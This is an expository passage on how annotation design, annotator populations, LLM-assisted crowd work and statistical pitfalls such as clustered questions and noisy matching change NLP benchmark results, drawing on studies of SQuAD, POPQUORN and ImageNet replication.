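GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its F1 rose by 32 points because the human labels it was scored against had moved closer to its answers. Llama 3.1's F1 rose by 35 points when people had seen its own suggestions. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity, producing the 38% in the table.

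This pull towards an initial suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring, can also change what a dataset appears to show about its subject. With the plain list, the majority found 19 quotes in which people said they based their vaccine decisions on data, compared with four without suggestions.

The assisted labels may not all be worse, because annotators could easily overlook one of the 20 themes and a suggestion might remind them of it. The experiment had no expert labels to test this against. But people who saw suggestions didn't fail basic comprehension checks more often, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. They also spent longer on each quote, 66 to 79 seconds against 54 in the control group, although they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

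The inflation probably extends to models other than the one that made the suggestions. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (F1 of 62) than either agreed with the unassisted annotators (47 and 44). Labels that shift towards GPT-4's answers would therefore tend to raise Llama's scores too. If annotators saw suggestions for one dataset but not for another, both models could appear to generalise poorly to the second.

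People also accept wrong suggestions when the task has a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that were taken from tables in company reports and presented as AI-generated. Some participants only had to flag errors, while others also had to enter the right number. Those who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Requiring a correction arguably changes the annotation procedure as well as the interface.

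### When the annotator is a language model

In 2023, Kern and colleagues wrote that no one knew whether language models were also sensitive to the structure of a labelling task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they are. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. In one version, the model gave the final label in response to a single prompt. In the other, it answered whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The comment counted as hostile only if both answers were "yes".

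| Result | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled anti-immigrant | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Agreement with human majority on 1,200 comments | 77.3% | 84.4% |

People had labelled 21.7% of those 1,200 comments as hostile. Asking a single question mostly added false alarms, especially where a comment combined words about immigration with a negative tone. In comments about welfare and economic competition, for example, the model marked 62% as hostile with one question and 34% with two. Splitting the question didn't help with comments about border control, where the model marked far more as hostile than people did in both versions.

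Hakimi and colleagues then trained four smaller classifiers on the labels. With 3,800 training comments, all four scored about two to five F1 points higher when trained on the two-question labels. With 24,774, the difference was at most 2.1 points, and one classifier did better with the single-question labels. More data apparently made up for much of the difference in label quality.

The two prompts differed in more than the number of questions. The single-question prompt was in English and counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant. This broader definition alone could account for many of the extra labels. The two-question prompt used the German guidelines the human annotators had read and asked for a sentence of reasoning for each answer. The human annotators had answered the same two questions, so the higher agreement may come partly from matching their task. Kern and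 colleagues found no advantage from matching layouts, but they had kept the definitions the same.

Hakimi and colleagues introduced the two questions because people struggled with a single yes-or-no question. Ten annotators in a pilot barely agreed on it, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.175. In a later pilot, six annotators who answered the two questions reached an alpha of 0.49. The guidelines were the same, but the six were new recruits who had passed a qualification round, so better annotators may account for some of the improvement.

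### The missing experiment on reading comprehension

Most of these studies involve subjective categories, and survey research suggests that questions of opinion are more sensitive to layout than questions of fact. There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the interface for writing or answering reading-comprehension questions. The closest is Bowman and colleagues' comparison of empty and pre-filled text boxes, but their annotators wrote sentences for natural language inference, not questions about a passage.

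In extractive question answering, the interface may affect where annotators start and end an answer more than which fact they choose. SQuAD's annotators highlighted text, while NewsQA's clicked on words. If one tool makes it easier to include an extra word, exact match would fall more than F1. A team could test this by randomly assigning annotators to either tool, giving them the same passages and questions, and scoring existing models against both sets of answers. To test the question-writing interface, the team could let half of a group of SQuAD-style writers copy and paste from the passage and block the other half from doing so, while telling everyone to use their own words.

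## How much do scores change when only the annotators change?

Models can lose more than ten points when different people write the training and test questions, even if both groups come from the same pool and follow the same instructions. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found this by splitting existing datasets by annotator.

The datasets were MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Workers wrote the OpenBookQA questions from scientific facts and the CommonsenseQA questions to link two everyday concepts. In both sets, a few people wrote most of the questions.

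| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share from the five most productive | BERT's accuracy | Accuracy with writer's identity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6 | 55.3 |

For the last column, the team labelled every example with a code identifying its writer. The code contains no information about science or everyday life, so it can only help a model that has learned something about how each person writes. The gains on OpenBookQA and MultiNLI are statistically significant, but the gain on CommonsenseQA is not (p = 0.12).

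BERT could often recognise the most productive writers from the text alone. Its F1 score was 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five writers in CommonsenseQA and 0.80 for one person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but it was below 0.5 for the top five in MultiNLI.

### Testing on new writers

The team then trained BERT on examples from most of the writers and tested it on examples from the rest. Each test set contained all the examples from either five of the less productive writers or one of the five most productive. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a random split of the same size, where the same writers can appear in both the training and test data.

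| Dataset | Five less productive writers per test set | One top writer per test set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 | −13.5, −5.8, −0.9, +3.1, +8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 | −3.8, −2.8, +1.6, +4.2, +7.7 |
| MultiNLI | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 | −3.0, −2.5, +0.8, +2.9, +4.6 |

The 23.3-point loss comes from a test set of only about 44 questions, so a single question is worth more than two points. The average loss across OpenBookQA's five groups, 16.7 points, is a safer estimate, especially since all five show a loss. CommonsenseQA's groups are just as small and show both gains and losses, so their results show little by themselves.

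The results for single writers mix transfer loss with difficulty, because some people write easier questions than others.

### Habits or harder questions?

To separate the effect of a writer's habits from the difficulty of their questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of each top writer's examples from the test set into the training set. They removed the same number of other training examples at random, so that the model did not benefit from having more data. A few more examples from the same writer should raise the model's score if it was unfamiliar with that writer's habits, but should make little difference if the questions are inherently hard.

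On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all ten writers, including the CommonsenseQA writer on whose questions BERT had started 7.7 points above the random split. These questions were apparently easy, so comparing the two scores would not have shown that BERT was losing points because it had not seen any of that writer's questions in training.

On MultiNLI, scores barely moved. This is probably not because the models saw too few of a writer's examples, since 10% of the top writer's examples is nearly 3,900, compared with about 130 for the top writer in OpenBookQA. The score differences between MultiNLI's writers therefore seem to come mostly from how difficult their examples are. Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and its more even spread of examples across writers make models less sensitive to any one writer.

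However, the test can't distinguish the effects of a writer's style from those of their subjects. Someone may write several questions about the same fact, and moving one into the training set could teach the model what it needs to answer the others. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets, which guards against both effects.

Testing a model on questions from writers it wasn't trained on doesn't always lower its score. In *Cascading Biases* (2022), a model trained on a random set of question writers and tested on the others reached 87.4% accuracy, about the same as the 87.1% from a split that ignored who wrote each question. Training on the fastest third of writers gave only 84.3%. The study links signs of shortcut-taking, such as working very fast, with questions that are less often valid and depend more on matching words. But the model trained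 on the fastest writers was tested on questions from slower ones, which may have been harder.

Annotators who only label text seem to influence a dataset less than those who write questions. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) trained models to predict individual annotators' labels and found little or no drop in performance on new annotators in four of five datasets. Labellers pick from a few options for a text someone else wrote, while question writers choose the subject, the wording and sometimes the wrong answers.

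### A sample that matches the US population

Geva and colleagues compared individual annotators within a pool. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) examines whether people from different backgrounds annotate the same material differently. Its dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific. The samples matched the US population in age, sex and race, and everyone earned $12 an hour.

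Pei and Jurgens asked participants to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, answer SQuAD questions, rewrite work emails to be more polite and rate the politeness of emails. They then used regression to estimate how answers to the same item varied with gender, race, age and education. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than the youngest group did. Men's and women's offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly.

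Reading comprehension is less subjective, but scores still varied between groups. People with graduate degrees scored about 6 F1 points higher than those who had only finished high school, and people aged 50 to 54 scored almost 12 points higher than the youngest group. Hispanic or Latino participants scored about 15 points lower than Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens point out that several of the racial differences mirror known inequalities in American education.

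Some of these differences may reflect how people highlight answers more than how well they read. When the researchers checked 50 questions on which people had lost points, they found that most people had located the answer but highlighted more text than SQuAD's reference answer included. In eight cases, the participants had answered correctly and lost points because SQuAD's reference answer was wrong.

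The combined answers of the whole sample had an F1 of 75, well below the 90.5 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for people on the original SQuAD. The comparison is partly unfair, because about 30% of POPQUORN's questions had no answer in the passage. But anyone who measures difficulty by the gap between human and model scores has to choose which people to test, and the same model may score below one group and above another.

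### How much do demographics explain?

Pei and Jurgens accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how harsh the raters were. Each participant rated about 50 comments, so one harsh rater in the 60-to-64 age group counted as about 50 pieces of evidence that people of that age are harsh.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the regression for offensiveness with a separate baseline for each annotator. None of the demographic effects remained significant, although the estimates hardly changed. The difference between Black and Asian participants went from 0.183 to 0.187, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.160.

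A standard formula from survey statistics shows why the uncertainty grew so much. If each person gives m ratings, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from stable differences between people, then the variance of an estimated group difference grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error grew 3.6 times, so the variance grew about 12.8 times. With m = 50, that implies a ρ of about 0.24. For comparing demographic groups, POPQUORN's 13,036 offensiveness ratings therefore carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The reanalysis covered only offensiveness, and it doesn't show that demographics have no effect, because the data are consistent with a racial difference of half a point as well as with none. The correction for the SQuAD answers should be smaller, because each person answered just ten questions.

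Another test of demographics is whether they help a model predict people's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, ran this test on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Their model had a separate output layer for each annotator, and they added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators between the groups at random.

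The real groups worked no better than the random ones. For men's labels, for example, the average F1 was 67.7 with real gender groups, 67.6 with random groups and 68.0 with no groups. The "ecological fallacy" of the title is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. The models had already learned from each person's own labels, however, which may have left little for demographics to add.

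That advantage disappeared in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei, Jurgens and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 3 on five subjective tasks, including POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness. For annotators already in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions, but adding their ID code improved them far more. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no benefit. The earlier gains had come mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which the model could use as an ID.

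Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the reverse, that demographics improved predictions and ID codes made them worse. They suggest that differences between the datasets or the models may explain the conflicting results.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer a partial reconciliation. They treat each label as a sum:

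label = typical view of the text + shift for the person's group + individual remainder

Averaging the labels of n people from one group reduces the variance of the individual remainder to 1/n of its original size but leaves the group's shift unchanged. For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the average of three labels has a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. With 81 labels, the average number per item in one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, the standard deviation is under 6 points. On a single text, a ten-point difference between groups would be undetectable with three labels but fairly clear with 81.

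In their three datasets, no single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text, or more than 2.6% in POPQUORN. Telling a language model about annotators and asking it to reason about their backgrounds barely changed its balanced accuracy for individual annotators (from 58.7 to 58.8). For the combined view of all annotators, accuracy rose from 67.3 to 69.0.

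Some of the gain on combined views might not depend on learning how the groups differ. A model that gives the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator can't reproduce a 60–40 split, but a model whose answers vary with the profile can, even if the variation doesn't match real differences between the groups. Shuffling the profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would test for this.

Small demographic effects matter little for any individual label, but they can still affect a comparison between two test sets. A slight shift in ratings can change the share of comments marked offensive if it runs in the same direction across thousands of comments.

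Percentages of variation also need careful interpretation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. Both results can hold if most tweets were clearly sexist or clearly not, because even a large difference in odds changes few labels on such tweets. Wang and colleagues' 6.2% is a percentage of a different total, which excludes the variation between texts.

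### Why the population is hard to isolate

Researchers can randomly assign people to a set of instructions, as Kaushik and colleagues did, or to a screen layout, as Kern and colleagues did, but not to an age, a nationality or ten years of professional experience. To study those traits, they can at best give the same items and instructions to different groups, which will still differ in more than the trait of interest.

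Comparisons between annotator groups can be misleading when the groups label different items. In one hate speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to slang and misspellings. But the comments with many such words had happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful, so the apparent effect came from how the data had been sampled.

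Comparing experts with crowdworkers adds other problems, because experts cost more and have less time. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares an expert, students, crowdworkers and a language model on finding what a review praises or criticises. The researchers judged the expert's labels the best. But the expert had time for only part of the work, and without a second expert, the researchers couldn't tell how far another would have agreed.

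*Whose Gold?* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using two benchmarks, MultiPref and MT-Bench, in which experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each. The two groups' majority labels differed on 23.6% of items in MultiPref and 30.5% in MT-Bench. The groups chose opposite winners on about 9% of the items where both had a clear preference. The AI models still ranked in the same order under both groups' labels.

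The order was stable, but the benchmarks rank only a small number of models. A longer list would probably include models with closer scores, whose order could change more easily. Not all of the 23.6% reflects a difference between experts and crowdworkers. In MultiPref, two experts judging the same item disagreed half the time, so a second group of experts would also have changed many labels.

Like Miller and colleagues' comparison of texts, a comparison of populations therefore needs a control, in this case a second sample from the same population. Maurer and colleagues approximated one by randomly dividing the annotators of D3CODE, an international dataset of offensive comments, into halves with similar demographics. Only about 50% of the effects they found appeared in both halves. If one half had been Prolific users and the other students, a researcher might have attributed the remaining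 effects to the change of population.

### Same rules, different workers

A pool of workers can change even when the rules for joining it stay the same. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated part of a 2019 study in which Mechanical Turk workers had summarised medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell the original summaries from ones written by ChatGPT, then ran it on the new summaries, collected in June 2023. It flagged 33% to 46% of them as ChatGPT's, depending on the threshold. The sample was small, with 46 summaries from 44 workers, but the classifier flagged none of the five that workers had typed without pasting.

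A month later, the team estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific had used a language model for the same kind of task. The team then tried to discourage this in a larger trial, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). Asking workers not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image reduced the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. Blocking copy and paste on its own reduced it only to 24.1%.

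SQuAD's makers blocked copying in their 2016 interface. The same block now also makes it harder to paste text into or out of a chatbot, so reusing the interface no longer reproduces its original effect. Quality checks may not reveal the change. The summaries flagged as machine-written were more alike, but they kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the others (40% compared with 31%).

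Workers on different platforms can also behave very differently under nearly identical entry rules. In the summer of 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave the same survey about drones to roughly 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. All were adults in the US with approval rates above 98%. The researchers suspected under 10% of the Prolific group of using a language model, but over 80% of the Mechanical Turk group. They inferred this from typing and pasting behaviour and could not confirm it, but detection errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

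The most direct measurement so far gives a much lower figure for Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 tasks they submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the tasks, and the rate did not rise over time. 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted tasks.

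This is compatible with the 2023 estimates, which came from a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Writing reading-comprehension questions is probably closer to summarising an abstract than to filling in an average survey. The 1% may be too low, since about three-quarters of the workers used other AI services whose histories the researchers didn't have. It may also be too high, since everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT.

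The effect on a test set depends on the share of questions that a chatbot writes. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher on generated questions than on human ones, a difference within the range that Gill and colleagues found. The model's overall score rises by 0.1 points if 1% of the questions are generated, and by 3.3 points if a third are. The average rate of chatbot use on a platform is a poor guide to this share when only a few people write the dataset. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and if a worker with that share used a chatbot for every question, the score would rise by 2.4 points.

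A worker can regularly use a chatbot and still meet the usual entry requirements. SQuAD's workers needed a 97% acceptance rate in 2016. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted tasks, about the same share as for unassisted ones. They also approved all 60 AI-assisted tasks that had a payment decision and whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

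## What can still go wrong when only one factor is varied on purpose?

A fixed pipeline and random assignment remove most of the problems that make SQuAD and NewsQA hard to compare. But one deliberate change can cause others, and what researchers do with the data afterwards can upset the balance between groups. Two papers therefore claim more than their designs allow. Miller and colleagues describe their four SQuAD test sets as "free of confounding factors" because the same pipeline and the same pool of crowdworkers produced all of them. Kaushik and colleagues attribute any difference between their groups' questions to whether the writers had a model to fool.

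### The text changes the questions

The questions people ask depend on what the text is about. Miller and colleagues labelled 192 questions from each test set by the reasoning they require. Some questions are worded differently from the passage, and the reader needs world knowledge to connect the two. For example, a review might mention a Labrador while the question asks about the reviewer's dog.

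| Share of questions (%) | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need world knowledge to match the wording | 8.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| Need more than one sentence | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Differ from the passage in sentence structure | 62.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 46.4 |

With samples this small, the difference in world knowledge between the two Wikipedia sets could be due to chance, but the rise on Reddit and Amazon is too large for that.

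These extra questions are not a confounder, because the change of text brought them about. They are a mediator, a step through which a cause has part of its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives definitions, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that separate the two routes. Applied to reading comprehension, they are:

- The total effect is the change in score when the text changes and the questions change with it.
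- The direct effect is the change in score when the text changes but the mix of questions stays as it was.
- The indirect effect is the change in score when the text stays the same but the mix of questions becomes the one that the new text would produce.

Here is an invented model's record on two kinds of text:

| Text | Score on plain questions | Score on world-knowledge questions | Share needing world knowledge |
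|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 90 | 70 | 10% |
| Reviews | 80 | 50 | 20% |

The model's overall score is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 88 on Wikipedia and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 on reviews, a total loss of 14 points. With the reviews' scores and Wikipedia's mix of questions, it would get 77, a direct loss of 11. With Wikipedia's scores and the reviews' mix, it would get 86, an indirect loss of 2. The remaining point is lost only when both the scores and the mix change, because moving to reviews lowers scores more on world-knowledge questions than on plain ones.

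Miller and colleagues estimated the indirect effect, though they didn't call it that. They took each model's SQuAD score for each kind of question and averaged those scores using the new test set's mix of questions. The actual loss on Reddit was 14.0 F1 points, but the mix of answer types (names, numbers, places and so on) predicted a loss of only two to three. Differences in sentence structure between question and passage predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and the reasoning labels in the table predicted almost none.

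The difference in how many questions require world knowledge cannot explain the whole average loss on Amazon. The share of these questions is 14.1 percentage points higher on Amazon than on the new Wikipedia set. If a model got all of them wrong and did equally well on everything else, it would lose at most 14.1 points, but the average loss beyond the control was 15.9. A more realistic model that scores 20 points lower on these questions than on others would lose 2.8 points.

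The recalculation can only capture differences that somebody has labelled. *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data* (2025) makes the general point that mediators may be unknown, hard to measure or too numerous to account for. For example, none of Miller and colleagues' labels records whether a question asks for a fact or an opinion, although reviews contain many opinions.

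These drops are therefore valid measures of the total effect, which is what matters to anyone who plans to run a SQuAD model on product reviews, since users will ask the kinds of questions that reviews prompt. The 15.9 points do not measure the direct effect, so a researcher cannot use them to determine whether informal prose confuses a model.

The design also creates other differences between the test sets. The new Wikipedia set, which serves as the control, has only 48 articles, with about 165 questions on each, so it covers far fewer subjects than the other sets. The *New York Times* set has 797 articles, and the Reddit and Amazon sets have 1,969 posts and 1,909 reviews, with about five questions per post or review. Miller and colleagues set the same entry requirements for workers on every text but don't describe assigning workers to texts at random, so workers may have picked the texts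 they liked.

Worse annotation on Amazon is unlikely to explain the drop, because the human testers scored about the same there as on the new Wikipedia set. Removing bad questions and answers by hand raised the average model's score by 0.86 points on Wikipedia and lowered it by 0.09 on Amazon, so cleaner data would widen the gap by about a point.

### One treatment, several changes

Random assignment can show that a treatment had an effect without showing which part of the treatment caused it. For example, only the adversarial writers in Kaushik and colleagues' trial could earn a bonus, and people might write harder questions for extra pay even with no model to fool. A fourth group, paid a bonus for questions that other people find difficult, would have shown how much effect the money has.

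The team also selected passages after the assignment. The BERT training sets cover 3,412 of the 10,000 passages, because the researchers kept a passage only if at least one adversarial question about it had fooled the model. All three training sets use the same passages, but the researchers chose those passages using the results of only one group.

Suppose the writers fool the model with 20% of their questions, whatever the passage. For each passage, the "random adversarial" set takes as many of the five questions as had succeeded, so passages with many successes supply more of the set. If p is the success rate, the share of successful questions in the set is

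p + (1 − p)/5 = 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36

The selection alone has raised the share from 20% to 36%. The standard questions get no such lift, since other people wrote them.

This matters because the difference in difficulty was small. BERT, the model these writers were trying to fool, answered 32.5% of the standard questions and 29.6% of the random adversarial ones exactly right. Selection could account for all of this 2.9-point gap, and for some of the 7.4 points that RoBERTa lost between the same two test sets. The trial is therefore weak evidence that trying to fool BERT made the average question harder.

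Quality control may have added to the imbalance. The team threw out all of a writer's work if at least 20% of that writer's checked questions were found invalid. Questions meant to trick a model are probably more often ambiguous, so this rule could have removed more people from the adversarial groups.

The comparison between the fooled and random adversarial questions avoids most of these problems because the same people wrote both, for the same pay and on the same passages. It therefore still supports the finding that discarding failed attempts makes training data worse on most datasets. The comparison with standard questions is also still valid, but it measures only the combined effect of instructions, feedback, bonus and selection, which is enough for a team that plans to copy all four.

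Nangia and colleagues' expert protocol has a similar problem, because it both taught workers and dismissed the weaker ones. Of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial, 20% qualified for the final round. Suppose the human-model gap on writers' questions naturally varies from writer to writer with a standard deviation of five points, an invented figure. Keeping the best fifth would then raise the average gap by 1.4 × 5 = 7 points, even without any teaching. The protocol's gain for RoBERTa was 6.9 points. Imperfect grading would make selection less effective, but selection could plausibly explain much of the result.

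The crowd protocol is only a partial control, because it kept the practice rounds and the dismissals but left most of the grading to crowdworkers. RoBERTa's gap was 2.7 points above the baseline, and UnifiedQA's was below it. Practice alone evidently does little, and the quality of the grades matters. But the grades determined both the feedback workers received and who was dismissed. To separate the two effects, a team could give one group expert feedback and dismiss nobody, then grade a second group without telling its members and keep only the best workers. Until someone runs that comparison, the result supports using the whole protocol but doesn't show that money is better spent on teaching than on screening.

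### Matching on a noisy measure

Models can score lower on a new test set even when it is collected by repeating the original steps. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new photographs, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

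ImageNet's makers gathered candidate pictures from the web and asked Mechanical Turk workers to pick out those that showed a given thing, such as a goldfish. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues took new pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and had at least ten workers judge each one. They sampled from these to match the original set's selection frequencies, and also tried two looser sampling rules.

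| Rule for choosing new images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Recht and colleagues checked by hand that all three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points. They concluded that the models fail on slightly harder images. The table also shows that a small error in matching selection frequency would lower accuracy by several points.

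Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found such an error. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of workers who would pick an image, and the best guess about the true share also depends on where the image came from. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out unclear images, while the Flickr candidates still included many. A high score for a Flickr image is therefore more likely to be due to chance than the same score for an ImageNet image.

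Suppose the true rates in the original set follow a Beta(9, 1) distribution, which has an average of 0.9, and those of the new candidates follow Beta(7, 3), with an average of 0.7. One image from each source gets four favourable votes out of five. For a Beta(a, b) distribution,

expected true rate = (a + favourable votes) / (a + b + all votes)

This gives (9 + 4)/15 = 0.87 for the original image and (7 + 4)/15 = 0.73 for the new one. Both images have the same votes, but their expected true rates are 13 percentage points apart. More votes shrink the difference but don't remove it. For example, with 32 favourable votes out of 40, the expected rates are 0.82 and 0.78.

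Engstrom and colleagues compare this to a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of fair ones. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads each time, and only new flips can distinguish them from the two-headed coins. The team therefore collected 40 new votes per image. The new set was slightly ahead in the original votes, at 73% against 71%, but behind in the new votes, at 80.7% against 85.2%.

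They then estimated how accurate models would be if the two sets matched. Using the 40 votes without correction reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise remaining in the votes reduced it to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 (±1.5) by another.

The new workers had better pay and stricter entry requirements than Recht and colleagues' workers, so the change of annotators might have affected the result. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues returned to the original votes and repeated the matching with only five votes per image. The drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause.

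Even 3.6 may be too high, because the calculation doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others. The original images had also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only the second.

Miller and colleagues avoided this bias in their SQuAD test sets because they matched passages on length, which a computer can count exactly. The bias could affect any language dataset that researchers filter by annotators' votes. Sugawara and colleagues called a question "high-agreement" if two people both gave the writer's answer. On three fresh votes, people scored 94.0 on the high-agreement questions from ordinary collection and 92.0 on the adversarial ones, so the adversarial questions were apparently still harder or less clear after passing the same filter. The difference could show up because the team had kept those three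 votes separate from the filter.

### When one factor changes the effect of another

Single-factor comparisons hold everything else at one setting, and the result may not apply at another. Sugawara and colleagues varied both the source text and the collection procedure, which makes it possible to check. Here are the human-model gaps for two of their seven sources, on high-agreement questions:

| Source of passages | Standard collection | Adversarial collection | Increase |
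|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (school exams) | 10.8 | 27.0 | 16.2 |
| ReClor (graduate admission exams) | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |

The graduate exams have the larger gap under standard collection, but the school exams do under adversarial collection. A researcher who had used only one procedure would have ranked the two sources in an order that is wrong for the other procedure. The difference between the two increases, 16.2 − 5.0 = 11.2 points, measures the interaction, which is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other.

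Most of this interaction comes from human accuracy, which fell by 1.1 points on RACE and 8.1 on ReClor between standard and adversarial collection, a difference of 7.0. Model accuracy fell by 17.3 and 13.1, a difference of 4.2. Adversarial writers working from ReClor's graduate exam texts seem to have written questions that were hard for people as well as models, and the human-model gap doesn't measure that shared difficulty.

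The interaction may also be partly chance. Each combination has only about 190 to 225 high-agreement questions, so the 11.2-point interaction has a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 points. This pair of sources also shows one of the largest contrasts among the 21 possible pairs. The increase was about 15 or 16 points for five of the seven sources and about 5 for ReClor and the narrative books from Project Gutenberg. Nobody predicted this apparent pattern, and the variation is not clearly more than chance would produce.

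Sugawara and colleagues used a factorial design, which means they collected data for every combination of the seven sources and two procedures. Each question counts towards both comparisons, so this design needs fewer questions than two separate experiments. It is also the only way to see an interaction between source and procedure.

With two settings for each of the four factors, a full factorial design needs 16 combinations. A team can use just eight if it chooses them so that every setting of each factor appears equally often with every setting of the others. It can then estimate each factor's separate effect as long as no three factors interact, but it can't tell some of the two-way interactions apart.

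In a two-by-two design, detecting an interaction takes four times as many questions as detecting a simple effect of the same size. A simple effect compares one half of the questions with the other, while an interaction compares two differences between quarters, which makes its standard error twice as large. If a model gets about 80% of questions right, estimating an interaction with a margin of error of three points requires about 2,700 questions in each of the four cells. With the 310 per cell that Sugawara and colleagues collected, before any filtering, the margin is about nine points.

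Small samples are a common problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluation statistics, cites earlier work showing that many standard NLP test sets are too small to support the differences that papers claim. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formula for error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred examples, because the formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. A large factorial design can easily leave individual cells with fewer than a few hundred examples.

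### Questions that share a writer or an article

Researchers usually calculate error bars as if each question were independent, but questions about the same article, or from the same writer, tend to be easy or hard together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for these clusters can more than triple the standard errors.

The formula that reduced POPQUORN's 13,036 ratings to the equivalent of about 1,000 also applies here. If each article has m questions, and differences between articles account for a share ρ of the variation in scores, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is only 0.02, the factor is 4.3 on the new Wikipedia set, where m is about 165, and the average margin of ±0.6 F1 points becomes about ±1.2. On the Amazon set, with five questions per review, the margin hardly changes. The original SQuAD test set has only 46 articles, so its scores are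 at least as uncertain as those on the new Wikipedia set. The 1.5-point drop on the control could then come entirely from which articles the two teams happened to draw. The drops on Reddit and Amazon are too large to explain this way.

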